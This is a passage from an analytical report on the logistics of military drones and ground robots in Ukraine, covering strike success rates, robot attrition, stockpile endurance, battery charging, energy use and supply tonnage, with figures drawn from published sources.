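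RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025, estimates that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024, which implies 2.5 to 5 launches for each drone that arrives. One drone may not be enough to destroy its target, because an FPV drone carries a small charge. Watling reports that a suitably modified tank can take 10 to 15 hits and remain repairable. At the 2024 rates, landing that many hits would take 25 to 75 drones.

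At 9,000 drones used a day, Ferguson's figure of 180,000 targets hit in May 2026 would give a success rate of about 65%, up from at most a third in 2025. Reusable bomber drones must account for some of those hits, so the FPV success rate has probably risen by less than that.

Watling's interviews also cast doubt on the 70–80% hit rate that CSIS reported for drones with terminal guidance. An experienced Ukrainian drone commander told him in August 2025 that his pilots would never use the software while they had a video picture, because it made them much less effective against most targets. Operators found it useful mainly against targets with a regular outline, such as antennas and air defence systems. Both accounts could be right if CSIS's figure comes from places where jamming would otherwise have cut the link. The software has also had more than a year to improve since that interview. But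 it would be rash to assume that terminal guidance cuts the number of drones a whole army needs by a factor of four or more.

FPV drones can be useful even when they hit nothing. Before an assault, Ukrainian units keep them over enemy positions to stop soldiers from moving, and Watling notes that many of these drones have no target.

Long-range drones have a lower success rate because they must cross hundreds of kilometres of air defence. RUSI's researchers, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russian air defenses are working better*, found in late 2025 that around 10 drones in a salvo of 100 to 150 reached a well-defended target, and these often did negligible damage. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, such a salvo costs between $2 million and $12 million, or $200,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that gets through. Across all Ukrainian strikes, fewer than 10% of munitions reached a target. At that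 rate, fewer than 700 of the 7,000 long-range drones that Ukraine launched in March 2026 would have reached one.

Russia also uses up missiles when it shoots down Ukrainian drones. Militarnyi relays RUSI's finding that Russia was using surface-to-air missiles faster than it could make them, especially for short-range systems. Plichta's *Precise Mass in Action* studied Ukraine's campaign from June 2022 to January 2025 and concluded that it imposed severe costs on Russia even though the drones were vulnerable to air defence. Ukraine can also choose undefended targets, because Russia has too many sites to protect them all. The campaign can therefore be worthwhile even if only 10% of the drones get through, but Ukraine must then keep supplying about ten drones for each one that does.

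### When heavy losses are a good bargain

Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukrainian forces sent six ground robots to retrieve him, and the Russians destroyed them all. A seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. At the typical price, the six lost robots cost about $144,000. As Bidochko argues, these losses look disastrous by the usual measures of attrition, but the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly through the same ground.

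If a soldier drove each of the example force's 1,000 daily supply trips at the same risk as the robots, the force would lose about 50 drivers a day, or 18,000 a year. Ukraine can replace a robot with money and some months of waiting, but it struggles to find recruits to replace drivers. Ukraine's General Staff credits ground robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. That figure probably reflects the best units, and the General Staff has an interest in the programme, but even a third of that effect would justify the expense.

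Robot losses are harder to justify when robots are scarce. The Khartiia commander in NV's report said his unit had too few carriers, so it was converting machine-gun robots into them and had to give up some fire support missions. When a unit is this short of robots, losing one means losing the next mission as well as $24,000. It also makes little sense to accept a 5% loss rate where a truck could do the job in reasonable safety, or to send a robot with a load of water that a cargo drone could drop.

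Losses can also defeat the purpose of the trip, however cheap the robots are. If four trips in five fail, a unit that sends three robots has a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of them arrives. The soldiers at the far end may then run out of ammunition or water, and someone may have to carry supplies to them on foot after all. In Watling's account, Ukrainian forces cut off a Russian position by making the enemy lose at least as much for each successful delivery as it brings in, even if some deliveries still get through. A robotic supply line fails at the same threshold.

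### How long a stockpile lasts

The number of trips a stockpile of robots can make is a better measure of the force it can sustain than the number of robots in it. Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute. If each robot lasted 15 to 20 trips, together they could make 225,000 to 300,000, enough to run the example force for 225 to 300 days. If each lasted only three or four trips, they could run it for 45 to 60 days.

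The number of days a stockpile of one-way drones lasts is its size divided by daily use. The Institute for the Study of War puts 2025 production of FPV drones at around two million in Russia and close to three million in Ukraine. The table uses those outputs as stockpile sizes and adds two smaller ones, including the American programme's target of 300,000.

| Stockpile | Days at 200,000 a month (Ukraine, 2025) | Days at 9,000 a day (Ukraine, 2026) | Days at 20,000 a day |
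|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 45 | 33 | 15 |
| 1 million | 150 | 111 | 50 |
| 2 million | 300 | 222 | 100 |
| 3 million | 450 | 333 | 150 |

New deliveries make a stockpile last longer. The number of days it lasts is its size divided by the difference between daily use and daily deliveries. An army that starts with a million drones, uses 20,000 a day and receives 8,200 a day (three million a year) can continue for about 85 days instead of 50. Once the stockpile is gone, the army can use only the 8,200 drones a day that its factories send, so it has to cut its strikes by more than half.

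The same calculation applies to a force large enough to threaten the balance of power. Suppose a country owns 500,000 ground robots, runs 100,000 trips a day and receives no replacements. If it loses a robot on 5% of trips, it loses 5,000 a day. After 80 days it has 100,000 left, the minimum it needs if each robot makes one trip a day. At a 10% loss rate it reaches that point in 40 days, and at the Kupiansk rate in 12 to 16 days.

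## Supplying power

Most ground robots in Ukraine run on batteries, so each of the example force's 1,000 daily trips must start with a charged battery. American units already struggle to charge far fewer machines. Brigadier General Troy Denomy, who oversees the US Army's ground combat programmes, said in Breaking Defense's *Army tells industry* (2026) that brigade commanders ration drone flights according to how much power they have for recharging. Army Times' *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* reports that the division moved its drones up to larger units partly to cut the number of batteries and charging stations.

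A robotic force needs a modest amount of energy by military standards. The harder task is charging thousands of batteries close to an enemy who is looking for the chargers.

### Energy per kilogram

Diesel contains about 12 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy per kilogram. A lithium-ion battery pack, including its casing and wiring, stores roughly 0.2 kWh per kilogram, a sixtieth as much. A small diesel generator turns only about a quarter of its fuel's energy into electricity and loses most of the rest as heat. That leaves about 3 kWh of electricity per kilogram of diesel, still 15 times what the battery pack stores.

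Small machines use batteries because an engine, generator and fuel tank are heavy even without fuel. For the example force's 30 km trip, which takes about 10 kWh, a robot needs either 50 kg of battery or 3.4 kg of diesel. If the engine and generator weigh 40 kg, diesel saves only about 7 kg. Over 100 km, the robot would need only about 50 kg of engine, generator and fuel, but nearly 240 kg of battery, partly because carrying the extra battery takes more energy.

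Electric motors are also quiet, cheap and simple. Quadcopters depend on them because they steer by changing the speed of each propeller many times a second, which piston engines do badly. Long-range one-way drones fly like small aeroplanes for hundreds of kilometres, and most burn fuel.

For a ground robot on level ground, range depends on how much of the total weight is battery:

range = battery share of weight × energy per kg × drive efficiency ÷ (rolling-resistance coefficient × g)

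Here g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The rolling-resistance coefficient is the force needed to keep a vehicle rolling, divided by the vehicle's weight. It is around 0.01 for a car on asphalt and around 0.15 on soft soil. This is why electric farm robots drain their batteries faster than vehicles on asphalt, as Olt, Liivapuu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing a Fertilizing Robot Application Considering Energy Efficiency*.

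With a coefficient of 0.15, a drive that delivers 60% of the battery's energy to the ground and a battery that holds 0.2 kWh per kilogram, a robot's range is about 290 km multiplied by the battery's share of its loaded weight. If the battery makes up a tenth of that weight, the robot can drive about 29 km. At the same loaded weight, doubling the battery doubles the range, but the extra 50 kg displaces a quarter of the example robot's 200 kg of cargo.

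Hovering drones gain even less from a bigger battery, because the power they need rises faster than their weight (roughly as weight to the power of 1.5). For a drone that weighs 1 kg without its battery, replacing a 1 kg battery with a 2 kg one lengthens the flight by only about 9%, and adding battery weight beyond 2 kg shortens it. Payload adds weight without adding energy, so every extra kilogram reduces flight time.

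### A day's energy for the example force

Suppose the robot weighs 300 kg and carries 200 kg. The force needed to keep it rolling over soft ground is 0.15 × 500 kg × 9.8 m/s², or about 735 newtons. Over 30 km that takes 22 megajoules, or 6.1 kWh, so a 60% efficient drive draws 10.2 kWh from the battery.

This is slightly too high for a robot that returns empty, which would use about 8 kWh, and about right for one that brings back a wounded soldier. The ground matters much more than the return load. The trip takes 3.4 kWh on a firm dirt track with a coefficient of 0.05 and 20 kWh in deep mud at 0.3, so a pack sized for soft soil would strand the robot halfway through the trip in deep mud.

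A thousand trips need about 10,000 kWh. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh, and a field generator turns perhaps 32% of that into electricity. Charging loses another 15%, leaving 2.7 kWh in the battery for each litre burned. The whole force therefore needs about 3,700 litres a day. That fuel weighs about 3 tonnes, compared with the 200 tonnes of cargo the robots set out with. A standard US Army tanker truck holds about 9,500 litres, enough for two and a half days.

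The Vepr robot provides a check on the estimate. It weighs about 350 kg, can carry the same weight and has two 1.5 kW motors, according to UNITED24 Media. Charter97 (2026) gives its top speed as 7.5 km/h empty and 4 km/h loaded. On the assumptions above, a 30 km round trip, fully loaded out and empty back, would take 10.7 kWh. This is less than the roughly 17 kWh the motors would use at full power for the whole trip, which would last nearly six hours. The estimate is also consistent with the lower loaded speed, since driving a loaded Vepr at 7.5 km/h over soft ground would take about 3.6 kW, more than its motors provide.

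Published ranges are harder to interpret because manufacturers rarely say which surface they apply to. The table lists several robots and the share of each one's loaded weight that would have to be battery for it to reach its published range on soft soil.

| Robot | Cargo | Published range | Battery share needed on soft soil | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerMIT | 300 kg | 10 km on one battery, 20 km on two | 3% or 7% | Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
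| HNOM-LM | 250 kg | 22 km | 8% | Dignitas Fund |
| Vepr | 350 kg | Nearly 40 km | 14% | UNITED24 Media |
| Murakha | 500 kg | 50 km | 17% | Dignitas Fund |
| Mamont (prototype) | 700 kg | 100 km | 34% | Defence Blog |
| Mandrill | Over 750 kg | Over 200 km | 69% or more | Janes |

The first four are plausible on bad ground. The TerMIT's figures are the most cautious, and the robot would need three batteries for the example trip. Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *TerMIT Drone and the Future of Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Ukraine* took those figures from the developer. The Dignitas Fund lists the HNOM-LM and the Murakha. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone maker launches self-driving wagon capable of lugging 210kg* gives the similar Gnom L2 a range of 50 km, more than double the HNOM-LM's, so range evidently depends heavily on the battery or test track.

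Defence Blog's *Ukrainian firm builds heavy electric UGV with 100km range* describes the Mamont, which would have to be one-third battery to cover 100 km of soft soil. The Mandrill would have to be two-thirds battery to cover its claimed range, reported by Janes, on the same ground, which leaves no room for a useful vehicle. On firm tracks the battery shares fall to 11% and 23%, so both range claims probably refer to decent roads.

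Engines are the obvious choice for longer distances. Ukraine's Protector robot has a combustion engine and carries 700 kg, the same as the Mamont, according to NextGen Defense. It can travel up to 400 km, four times as far as the Mamont, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (*Range of up to 400 km*).

### Chargers, generators and spare packs

A single tanker can deliver the example force's fuel, but charging batteries with it takes far more equipment. The German military power systems maker VINCORION (2026) lists a 20 kW field generator that weighs up to 1.75 tonnes. Allowing for charging losses, the force would need 25 of them running at full power day and night, or about 50 running 12 hours a day, weighing up to 88 tonnes in total. Each of the 50 could serve one site that charges 20 robots a day on about 74 litres of diesel.

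Real units would need more, because they seldom run a generator at full power. McLachlan and Goodson (2025) found in *Best Practices on Operationalizing Battlefield Energy* that one American brigade often ran 15 and 30 kW generators at less than a tenth of their capacity. Planners also have to allow for generators that have broken down or are being moved. Where the civilian grid still works, crews can charge from it and keep the generators in reserve.

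The number of packs the force needs depends on charging time and on when the robots go out. At 5 km/h a trip takes six hours. If charging takes four hours and handling two, each pack can go out twice a day, and 500 packs are enough for trips spread evenly around the clock. If all the robots go out on the same night, the force needs 1,000 packs. The 50 robots lost each day usually take their packs with them, so the force needs a supply of new battery cells as well as new robots.

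A short range also forces operators to put chargers closer to the enemy. The Plastun, a 35 kg Ukrainian robot, has a rated range of 25 km, but according to Censor.NET's *Risk-free evacuation*, it could work only 10 to 12 km from its charging point. That point therefore had to be close to the front, where people risked their lives to service the equipment. The robot also had to take the shortest route, often through areas that drones and mortars covered.

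Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, told the conference covered by Breaking Defense that generators were loud, hot and easy to see. A unit can put them in cellars or further back, but then someone has to bring the charged batteries forward, which adds trips across the kill zone. Ukrainian robots already carry fuel and drone batteries on such trips, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*.

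A force 100 times as large would need 1 GWh a day, or about 370,000 litres of diesel. That is 39 tanker loads, a substantial but familiar task for a large army. It would also need 2,500 to 5,000 generators of this size, matching chargers and 50,000 to 100,000 battery packs. A government that announces a large order of robots without the chargers is therefore further from fielding them than it appears. The American programme for buying uncrewed systems in bulk may have this weakness. Nick Johnson, a US Navy officer, warned in *Replicator 3 Should Be the Sustainment Revolution* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that the United States was fielding thousands of these systems without a credible plan to store, service or power them.

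### Drones that use a battery once

An FPV drone carries a battery of roughly 0.15 kWh that weighs a little under a kilogram. Charging 9,000 of these batteries a day, Ukraine's rate of use in 2026, takes about 1.4 MWh, or 500 litres of diesel. This is far less than the example force needs, and crews can charge many of the batteries well behind the front because lithium batteries keep most of their charge for weeks.

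The batteries themselves are the larger burden, since each strike destroys one. At 9,000 drones a day, Ukraine would use up nearly 7 tonnes of batteries daily and almost 500 MWh of cells a year, about as much as in 8,000 electric cars. A large cell factory makes that much in a week or two, but FPV drones need very fast-discharging cells, which not every factory makes.

Reconnaissance drones return, so their batteries can be reused, but someone has to keep changing them. A small quadcopter that flies for 35 minutes on 0.08 kWh needs about 41 flights to watch one area for a whole day. Those flights use only about 3 kWh, a third of one supply trip, but they require 41 battery changes. If each battery takes an hour to charge, the crew needs at least three batteries. Colonel Joshua Glonek, who commanded an American brigade in a winter exercise in Germany, said in Defense One's *Chilling effects*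 (2025) that the first thing to do whenever a drone lands is to put its batteries on a charger.

A drone's radio link can limit its range before its battery does. One of Molloy's interviewees said an ordinary Mavic quadcopter could fly 3 km, but his unit got it to fly 15 km out and back by changing the antennas and adding signal boosters. Presumably the original battery had enough energy for much more than 3 km, and the radio link was the limit.

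### Humanoids

A humanoid drawing 500 watts for 20 hours uses 10 kWh a day, about as much as one supply trip by a ground robot. An army of 100,000 would use 1 GWh a day, or 42 MW on average, which a small gas-fired power station can supply. Generating that energy in the field would take 370,000 litres of diesel a day, the same as for the enlarged example force. That is 3.7 litres, or about 3 kg, per humanoid. The food and drinking water a soldier needs each day weigh more, so energy use is not a reason to dismiss the idea of a humanoid army.

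Battery life is a bigger problem. Humanoids on sale in 2026 run for roughly two to five hours per charge, by rough public estimates. A humanoid with a 2 kWh pack, which weighs about 10 kg, would run for four hours at 500 watts and need five full charges to work 20 hours a day. At 2 kW each charge takes at least an hour, so work and charging would take 25 hours a day. The humanoids would have to swap packs instead, and an army of 100,000 would need 500,000 swaps a day. If charging and handling take two hours per pack, the army needs at least 50,000 spare packs as well as the 100,000 in use.

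A humanoid walking at 4 km/h could cover 16 km on that pack, or 8 km each way. Estimates of the kill zone's depth start at about 20 km, so the humanoid could not cross it and return without a fresh pack. It would also use more energy to haul cargo. Carrying 20 kg over 30 km would take about 190 watt-hours per kilogram delivered, compared with about 50 for the example robot. This helps explain why the supply robots in Ukraine run on wheels and tracks.

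These limits are much weaker away from a front line. Humanoids guarding buildings in their own country could charge from the grid and walk a few metres to change a battery.

### Cold, heat and computing

Freezing temperatures cut drone flight times in half during Glonek's exercise, and ice formed on the propellers. Cold slows the reactions inside a lithium battery, so its voltage drops too low while it still holds some charge. If the example force lost half its usable battery capacity to cold, crews would have to handle two packs per trip instead of one. Fuel use would rise much less, because a battery that comes back half full takes less energy to recharge. Large packs lose less capacity than small ones because they hold heat better.

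The commander of a Ukrainian robot unit told Militarnyi, according to Euromaidan Press, that ground robots handled up to 80% of his unit's deliveries in summer 2025 but only about 50% later in the year. He attributed the drop partly to the weather and partly to having too few machines. Mud probably explains some of it.

Heat makes robots easier to find. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told France 24's *Ukraine's drone war is also being waged on the ground* (2025) that the enemy detects ground robots by the heat from their batteries. On the example trip, the 40% of the energy that never reaches the ground becomes about 4 kWh of heat, or nearly 700 watts over six hours, compared with about 100 watts from a person at rest. A diesel engine doing the same job would add roughly 5,000 watts, so switching to fuel extends the range but makes the robot much easier to see with a thermal camera.

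Overheating can also disable a robot. Internal Russian military documents obtained by Ukrainska Pravda (*Russia's army of robots*, 2026) describe running gear faults that led to overheating and failed electronics in two Russian robots, the Kurier and the Bogomol. The robots also had battery and camera malfunctions.

Computers for autonomous driving or target recognition draw about 10 to 130 watts, by rough public figures, and a satellite terminal can add 50 to 100. A 10-watt module shortens the flight time of an FPV drone, whose motors use several hundred watts, by about 2%. A ground robot with 175 watts of computing and communications would use about 1 kWh on them during a six-hour trip, a tenth of the total. Standing still for two days, it would use 8.4 kWh, most of a 10 kWh pack. Extra autonomy therefore uses little of a moving machine's energy, but a robot that waits in ambush or guards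 a position has to sleep most of the time or get fresh batteries every couple of days.

### What reduces the burden

The best-tested remedy is to store energy in batteries, so that generators need not run when and where power is used. In a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, American battalion command posts paired their 30 kW generators with storage batteries and ran the generators for only six hours a day, as McLachlan and Goodson report. Small teams ran radios and drones for 56 to 96 hours on one storage module, with no generator. McLachlan and Goodson want armies to rotate batteries the way they rotate water containers, sending full ones forward and bringing empty ones back. The batteries must still be charged, but the noise and heat of generating power can be kept far from the soldiers. This works for radios and small drones because they use little energy. A supply robot that uses 10 kWh per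 trip would empty any of the larger modules they describe, which hold 1 to 10 kWh.

The TerMIT's maker designed it for quick battery replacement, so the robot can leave again while its old pack charges. But swapping packs does not reduce the number of packs or generators needed.

Vehicles can double as generators. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fitted its squad vehicles with inverters, which convert the vehicles' current to mains voltage. Its commander told Defense One (*Could the Army's light squad vehicle power battlefield drones?*, 2026) that this effectively gave every squad its own generator without having to tow one. He still wanted hybrid generators of up to 10 kW, one of which would charge one supply robot in about an hour.

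Hybrid drives put the generator inside the robot. The THeMIS, a 1,650 kg Estonian robot, runs for up to 15 hours with its diesel engine and up to 1.5 hours on the battery alone, according to its maker, Milrem Robotics. Janes gives lower figures of 8 to 10 hours and 0.5 to 1 hour. Much larger hybrids also have far less range on the battery alone. ST Engineering's *Hybrid Electric Drive* brochure, for a kit that fits vehicles of 15 to 20 tonnes, lists a range of 780 km on 212 litres of fuel and a 64 kWh battery, but only 12 km off-road on the battery. The two ranges must assume very different driving. Such a vehicle can approach on its engine and drive the last few kilometres quietly on its battery. At walking pace, a THeMIS covers about 5 km in an hour on its battery, which is too short to cross a kill zone and return unheard.

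Fuel cells, which turn hydrogen or another fuel into electricity without burning it, have looked promising for years. Around 2019 a Milrem engineer told UST Media that they could supply quiet auxiliary power for up to 15 hours, but that using them to drive the vehicle would be very difficult because of their size and complexity. Denomy said in 2026 that some new fuel-cell technology was encouraging, which suggests that the army was still waiting for it. Makers say a power cable can keep a hovering drone up for a day or more. The cable also holds the drone in one place, at a height of about 100 metres. This suits a lookout or a radio relay but not an attack.

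Solar panels are quiet and need no fuel, but they are too weak for vehicles. The largest portable arrays that McLachlan and Goodson list produce 600 watts. With four hours of full sun a day, one array would need more than four days to collect enough energy for a single supply trip, and the example force would need over 4,000 arrays. One panel can be enough for a lone radio or sensor. Johnson proposes small nuclear reactors for regional maintenance bases. A one-megawatt reactor could meet the example force's daily charging needs twice over, but it would have to be a long way from the enemy.

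Better batteries would help most with range. The Ukrainian company PAWELL Battery replaced the Plastun robot's pack with a solid-state one, which it says holds about 60% more energy per kilogram and weighs twice as much. Those figures imply 3.2 times the energy, less than the fourfold gain that *Risk-free evacuation* reports. That would still extend the robot's range from 25 km to about 75 km, the lower end of the company's estimate of 75 to 100 km. With that range, the robot could detour through low ground, wait under cover or visit several positions in one outing, and its charging point could be much further back.

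Car makers are developing this technology faster than armies are. The Chinese company Sunwoda has a production-ready solid-state battery that stores 400 watt-hours per kilogram, nearly double the average for electric cars, according to Notebookcheck. Live Science's *Chinese EV maker claims it's engineered the world's first semi-solid-state EV battery* (2026) explains that whole packs store less per kilogram than cells, and the developers of one such pack hope to exceed 340 watt-hours per kilogram. At that density, the example robot's pack would shrink from 50 kg to 30 kg, or the robot could keep a 50 kg pack and drive 50 km. Notebookcheck also reports that the carmaker Dongfeng's solid-state battery kept 72% of its capacity at −30°C, better than ordinary lithium cells. E-Mobility Engineering's *ESOX integrates Donut Lab solid-state batteries* reports that one maker claims over 99% at that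 temperature, which would be remarkable if it held up in the field.

Charging is also getting faster in the laboratory. S&P Global's *Chinese researchers unveil 451.5 Wh/kg solid-state battery* describes cells that could fully charge in about three minutes, while a crew loads the cargo. But charging a pack with 10 kWh in three minutes takes 200 kW, the full output of ten of VINCORION's generators. A force with such batteries would need far fewer spare packs but would have to bring more generators or large storage batteries to each charging point.

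## Carrying supplies through the kill zone

Ordinary trucks have to bring the cargo to where the example force's robots start their 30 km trips. Robots have taken over only the last stretch between the depot and the trench, the shortest and most dangerous part of the journey.

### From the depot to the trench

According to Bidochko, large trucks in Ukraine take supplies to distribution points in the rear. Crews there move the loads onto pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and soldiers carry them the rest of the way on foot. Ground robots and heavy cargo drones now handle some or all of the last few stages.

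Loads shrink at each transfer, so the number of journeys grows. The table shows how many journeys each kind of carrier would need to move the example force's 200 tonnes a day. The drone's load comes from Molloy, and the other numbers are rough public estimates.

| Carrier | Load | Journeys for 200 tonnes | Time to cover 15 km if nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck | 10 tonnes | 20 | 20 minutes |
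| Pickup | 1 tonne | 200 | 30 minutes |
| Ground robot | 200 kg | 1,000 | 3 hours |
| Soldier on foot | 20 kg | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| Heavy cargo drone | 15 kg | 13,300 | 20 minutes |

Transfers also take labour. If one person can move a tonne an hour, moving 200 tonnes a day from trucks to pickups and again from pickups to robots takes 400 hours of work, or 50 people on eight-hour shifts. They work beside parked vehicles and stacked ammunition, and Bidochko notes that each transfer creates patterns that Russian reconnaissance can spot. Loading robots straight from the trucks would halve the labour, but the trucks would have to come closer to the front or the robots would have to drive further.

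A conventional army would find it even harder to carry supplies through the kill zone. Small Wars Journal's *Contested Logistical Resupply to the Zero Line* (2025), by a serving and a retired American officer, describes a US tank battalion's supply column as six fuel trucks, a large water trailer and 10 to 20 cargo trucks, which usually keep to main roads. The battalion's forward supply post is 5 to 10 km behind the front line, which in Ukraine would put it well inside the kill zone.

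Denys Perch, commander of Ukraine's 107th Territorial Defence Brigade, said that pickups no longer reach his forward positions and that some of those positions are three days away on foot. According to Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine's front now*, he would rather park his armoured vehicles than put soldiers in them, because Russian forces send dozens of drones after each one. His brigade flies more than 1,500 supply missions a month with heavy bomber drones alone. At 15 kg per mission, that is about 22 tonnes, which ground robots could carry in 75 to 110 trips. The drones carry less per trip, but they arrive in minutes and are not slowed by mud.

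### How much the robots carry

Ukraine's national count covers supply and evacuation missions by ground robots. Units log each mission in DELTA, the army's battlefield data system, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, verify it. The monthly totals below come from Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). The last column is based on an assumed load of 200 to 300 kg per mission, the typical load given in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Machines instead of people* (2026). It is an upper estimate because some missions were evacuations.

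| Month (2026) | Missions | Missions per day | Tonnes per day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 | 48–73 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 | 57–85 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 | 59–88 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 | 74–110 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 | 91–136 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 | 111–167 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 | 129–193 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 | 162–243 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 | 190–285 |
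| October | 31,398 | 1,013 | 203–304 |

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gave 25,143 missions for August, seven more than the later series, presumably because officials kept correcting the records. Growth in the daily mission rate slowed from 26% in August to 17% in September and 7% in October, when the autumn mud sets in.

Part of the growth may come from better reporting. Units earn points for completed missions and can exchange them for drones and robots (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics*, 2026), so they have a good reason to log every trip. *Ukraine’s robot army is exploding in size* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reported that the number of units using ground robots rose from 67 to 167 in four months, while monthly missions rose from about 2,900 in November 2025 to over 9,000 in March. If the two periods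 match, each unit averaged about 43 missions in November and 54 in March, so most of the increase came from new units.

The most impressive tonnages come from single units. The 3rd Assault Brigade's monthly robot deliveries grew from 30 tonnes in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a year later, according to Bidochko. At 200 to 300 kg a trip, 300 tonnes takes 1,000 to 1,500 missions, or 13–20% of the national count for January 2026. A brigade with such a large share of the country's robot missions is a poor guide to ordinary brigades. An air assault brigade that Euromaidan Press described in 2025 moved only 10 to 12 tonnes a month by drone.

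That air assault brigade's 10 to 12 tonnes made up roughly 80% of its deliveries to the front line, so a high percentage can go with a very small tonnage. Other units also report high shares:

- The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment makes up to 90% of its deliveries by ground robot, according to Bidochko.
- A battalion commander in the Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, put the corps' share at about 80% in November, as EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) relays.
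- The Lowy Institute quotes a colonel who gave 70% for his brigade.

None of these is a national figure, and units that are enthusiastic about robots are more likely to talk about them. The shares also leave out the trucks that bring supplies to the robots.

Bidochko reports that combat accounts for 2% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade. In *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War* (Koval, 2026), an officer in the brigade's robot battalion says that logistics made up about 95% and that software schedules deliveries much as a food delivery app does. National figures are less clear. ASPI's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* quotes a ground forces officer who said that only 47% of missions were supply or evacuation, which would leave over half for work such as laying mines, clearing them and fighting. The ministry's monthly series doesn't resolve the difference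 because it now counts only supply and evacuation, although Euromaidan Press described the March total as including combat.

Nearly all the weight that aerial drones and ground robots carry goes towards the front. Ukraine's National Guard has used them to deliver almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and evacuate 499 people, some of them dead, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026). At 80 kg each, the evacuees weighed about 40 tonnes, less than 1% of the cargo, so most robots drive home empty.

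### How fast a load moves

In March 2026, Ukrainian commanders near Pokrovsk had to evacuate a wounded soldier along a route they judged too exposed and too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. They sent a Bizon ground robot, which drove about 12 km each way. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact with its operators, but it brought the soldier out alive. Bidochko reports that the mission took 12 hours, so the robot averaged about 2 km/h, less than half of walking pace.

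At the Bizon's pace, the example force's six-hour round trip would take 15 hours. With trips spread evenly around the clock, the force would have 625 robots out at any moment instead of 250, and each would spend two and a half times as long within reach of enemy drones. Some journeys have been even slower. A navigator interviewed in CEPA's *Mechanical medics transform Ukraine’s frontline* needed two and a half hours to guide a robot carrying a casualty over 1.7 km because its satellite link kept dropping. He attributed the robot's survival to luck and thought that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

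Routine supply runs are quicker. The Lowy Institute reports that one Ukrainian unit used a single TerMIT robot for 18 trips in a month, totaling 88.5 hours on the move. Each trip averaged just under five hours, close to the six in the example. But the robot was moving for only 12% of the month and made 0.6 trips a day. At that rate, the example force would need about 1,670 robots in service to make 1,000 trips a day, plus any under repair.

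Waiting for darkness probably explains some of the idle time. According to ASPI, units avoid running ground robots by day because movement is easy to spot. Around midsummer, eastern Ukraine has only about eight hours between sunset and sunrise, enough for one six-hour trip. If the example force made all its trips in those hours, about 750 robots would be on the tracks at once. A robot that needed 15 hours for the trip would have to hide during the day or drive in daylight.

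### What soldiers and robots need

A soldier in a forward position needs roughly 2 kg of food and 5 kg of water a day. Ammunition, batteries and heating fuel bring the total to perhaps 10 kg on a quiet day and much more in heavy fighting. A robot also needs substantial supplies once losses are included.

| | Main needs per day | Total per day | Where it has to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier in a trench | Food 2 kg, water 5 kg, other supplies 3 kg | 10 kg | The trench |
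| Supply robot making one trip | Diesel for charging 3 kg, replacement robots 15 kg, spare parts 2 kg | 20 kg | The launch point |
| Armed robot holding a position | Fresh batteries 21 kg, ammunition 10 kg | About 30 kg | The position |

The 15 kg for replacements is 5% of a 300 kg robot, because the example force loses that share on every trip. The figures for spare parts and ammunition are guesses. The battery figure assumes that the armed robot keeps its computer and radio running all the time, which takes a 42 kg pack every two days.

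One armed robot therefore needs about the same weight of supplies as three soldiers. This is a reasonable trade if the robot does the work of three soldiers, and no one dies when the enemy hits it, but it does not solve the supply problem.

An FPV drone with its battery and charge weighs roughly 3 to 4 kg, so a crew that launches 20 a day needs 60 to 80 kg of them. Ukraine's 9,000 drones a day weigh 27 to 36 tonnes, about as much as 600 to 800 heavy artillery shells. That is a modest load for a whole army, but the drones take up far more room than shells and must reach hundreds of scattered crews.

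In 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade moved up to 40 tonnes a week to sustain five battalions, Euromaidan Press reported. That is up to 5.7 tonnes a day, enough for 570 soldiers at 10 kg each, or about 115 per battalion. The estimate above looks about right, since so few soldiers now hold the front line itself and drone crews take part of the tonnage.

### Robots that supply robots

Robots that carry supplies also need supplies. For the example force, this extra load is small at first. Its launch points need about 20 tonnes of diesel, spare parts and replacement robots a day to send out 200 tonnes of cargo. That adds two truckloads to the 20 that bring the cargo. Every 1,000 operators, mechanics and loaders need another 10 tonnes a day. If losses are spread evenly over the round trip, half of them happen on the way out and destroy about 5 tonnes of cargo. The remaining 195 tonnes would be enough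 to supply 19,500 soldiers or 6,500 armed robots.

The problem gets worse with distance. If drones force the trucks to stop 30 km from the trenches instead of 15, a second group of robots could take over the cargo at a relay halfway, but those robots also need power. If the first group brings them a charged 50 kg battery pack for every 200 kg they carry onward, a fifth of the weight reaching the relay is batteries. Even with no cargo lost on the way, only 160 of the 200 tonnes would get to the trenches. Each additional 15 km would need another relay, leaving 128 tonnes with two relays and 102 with three.

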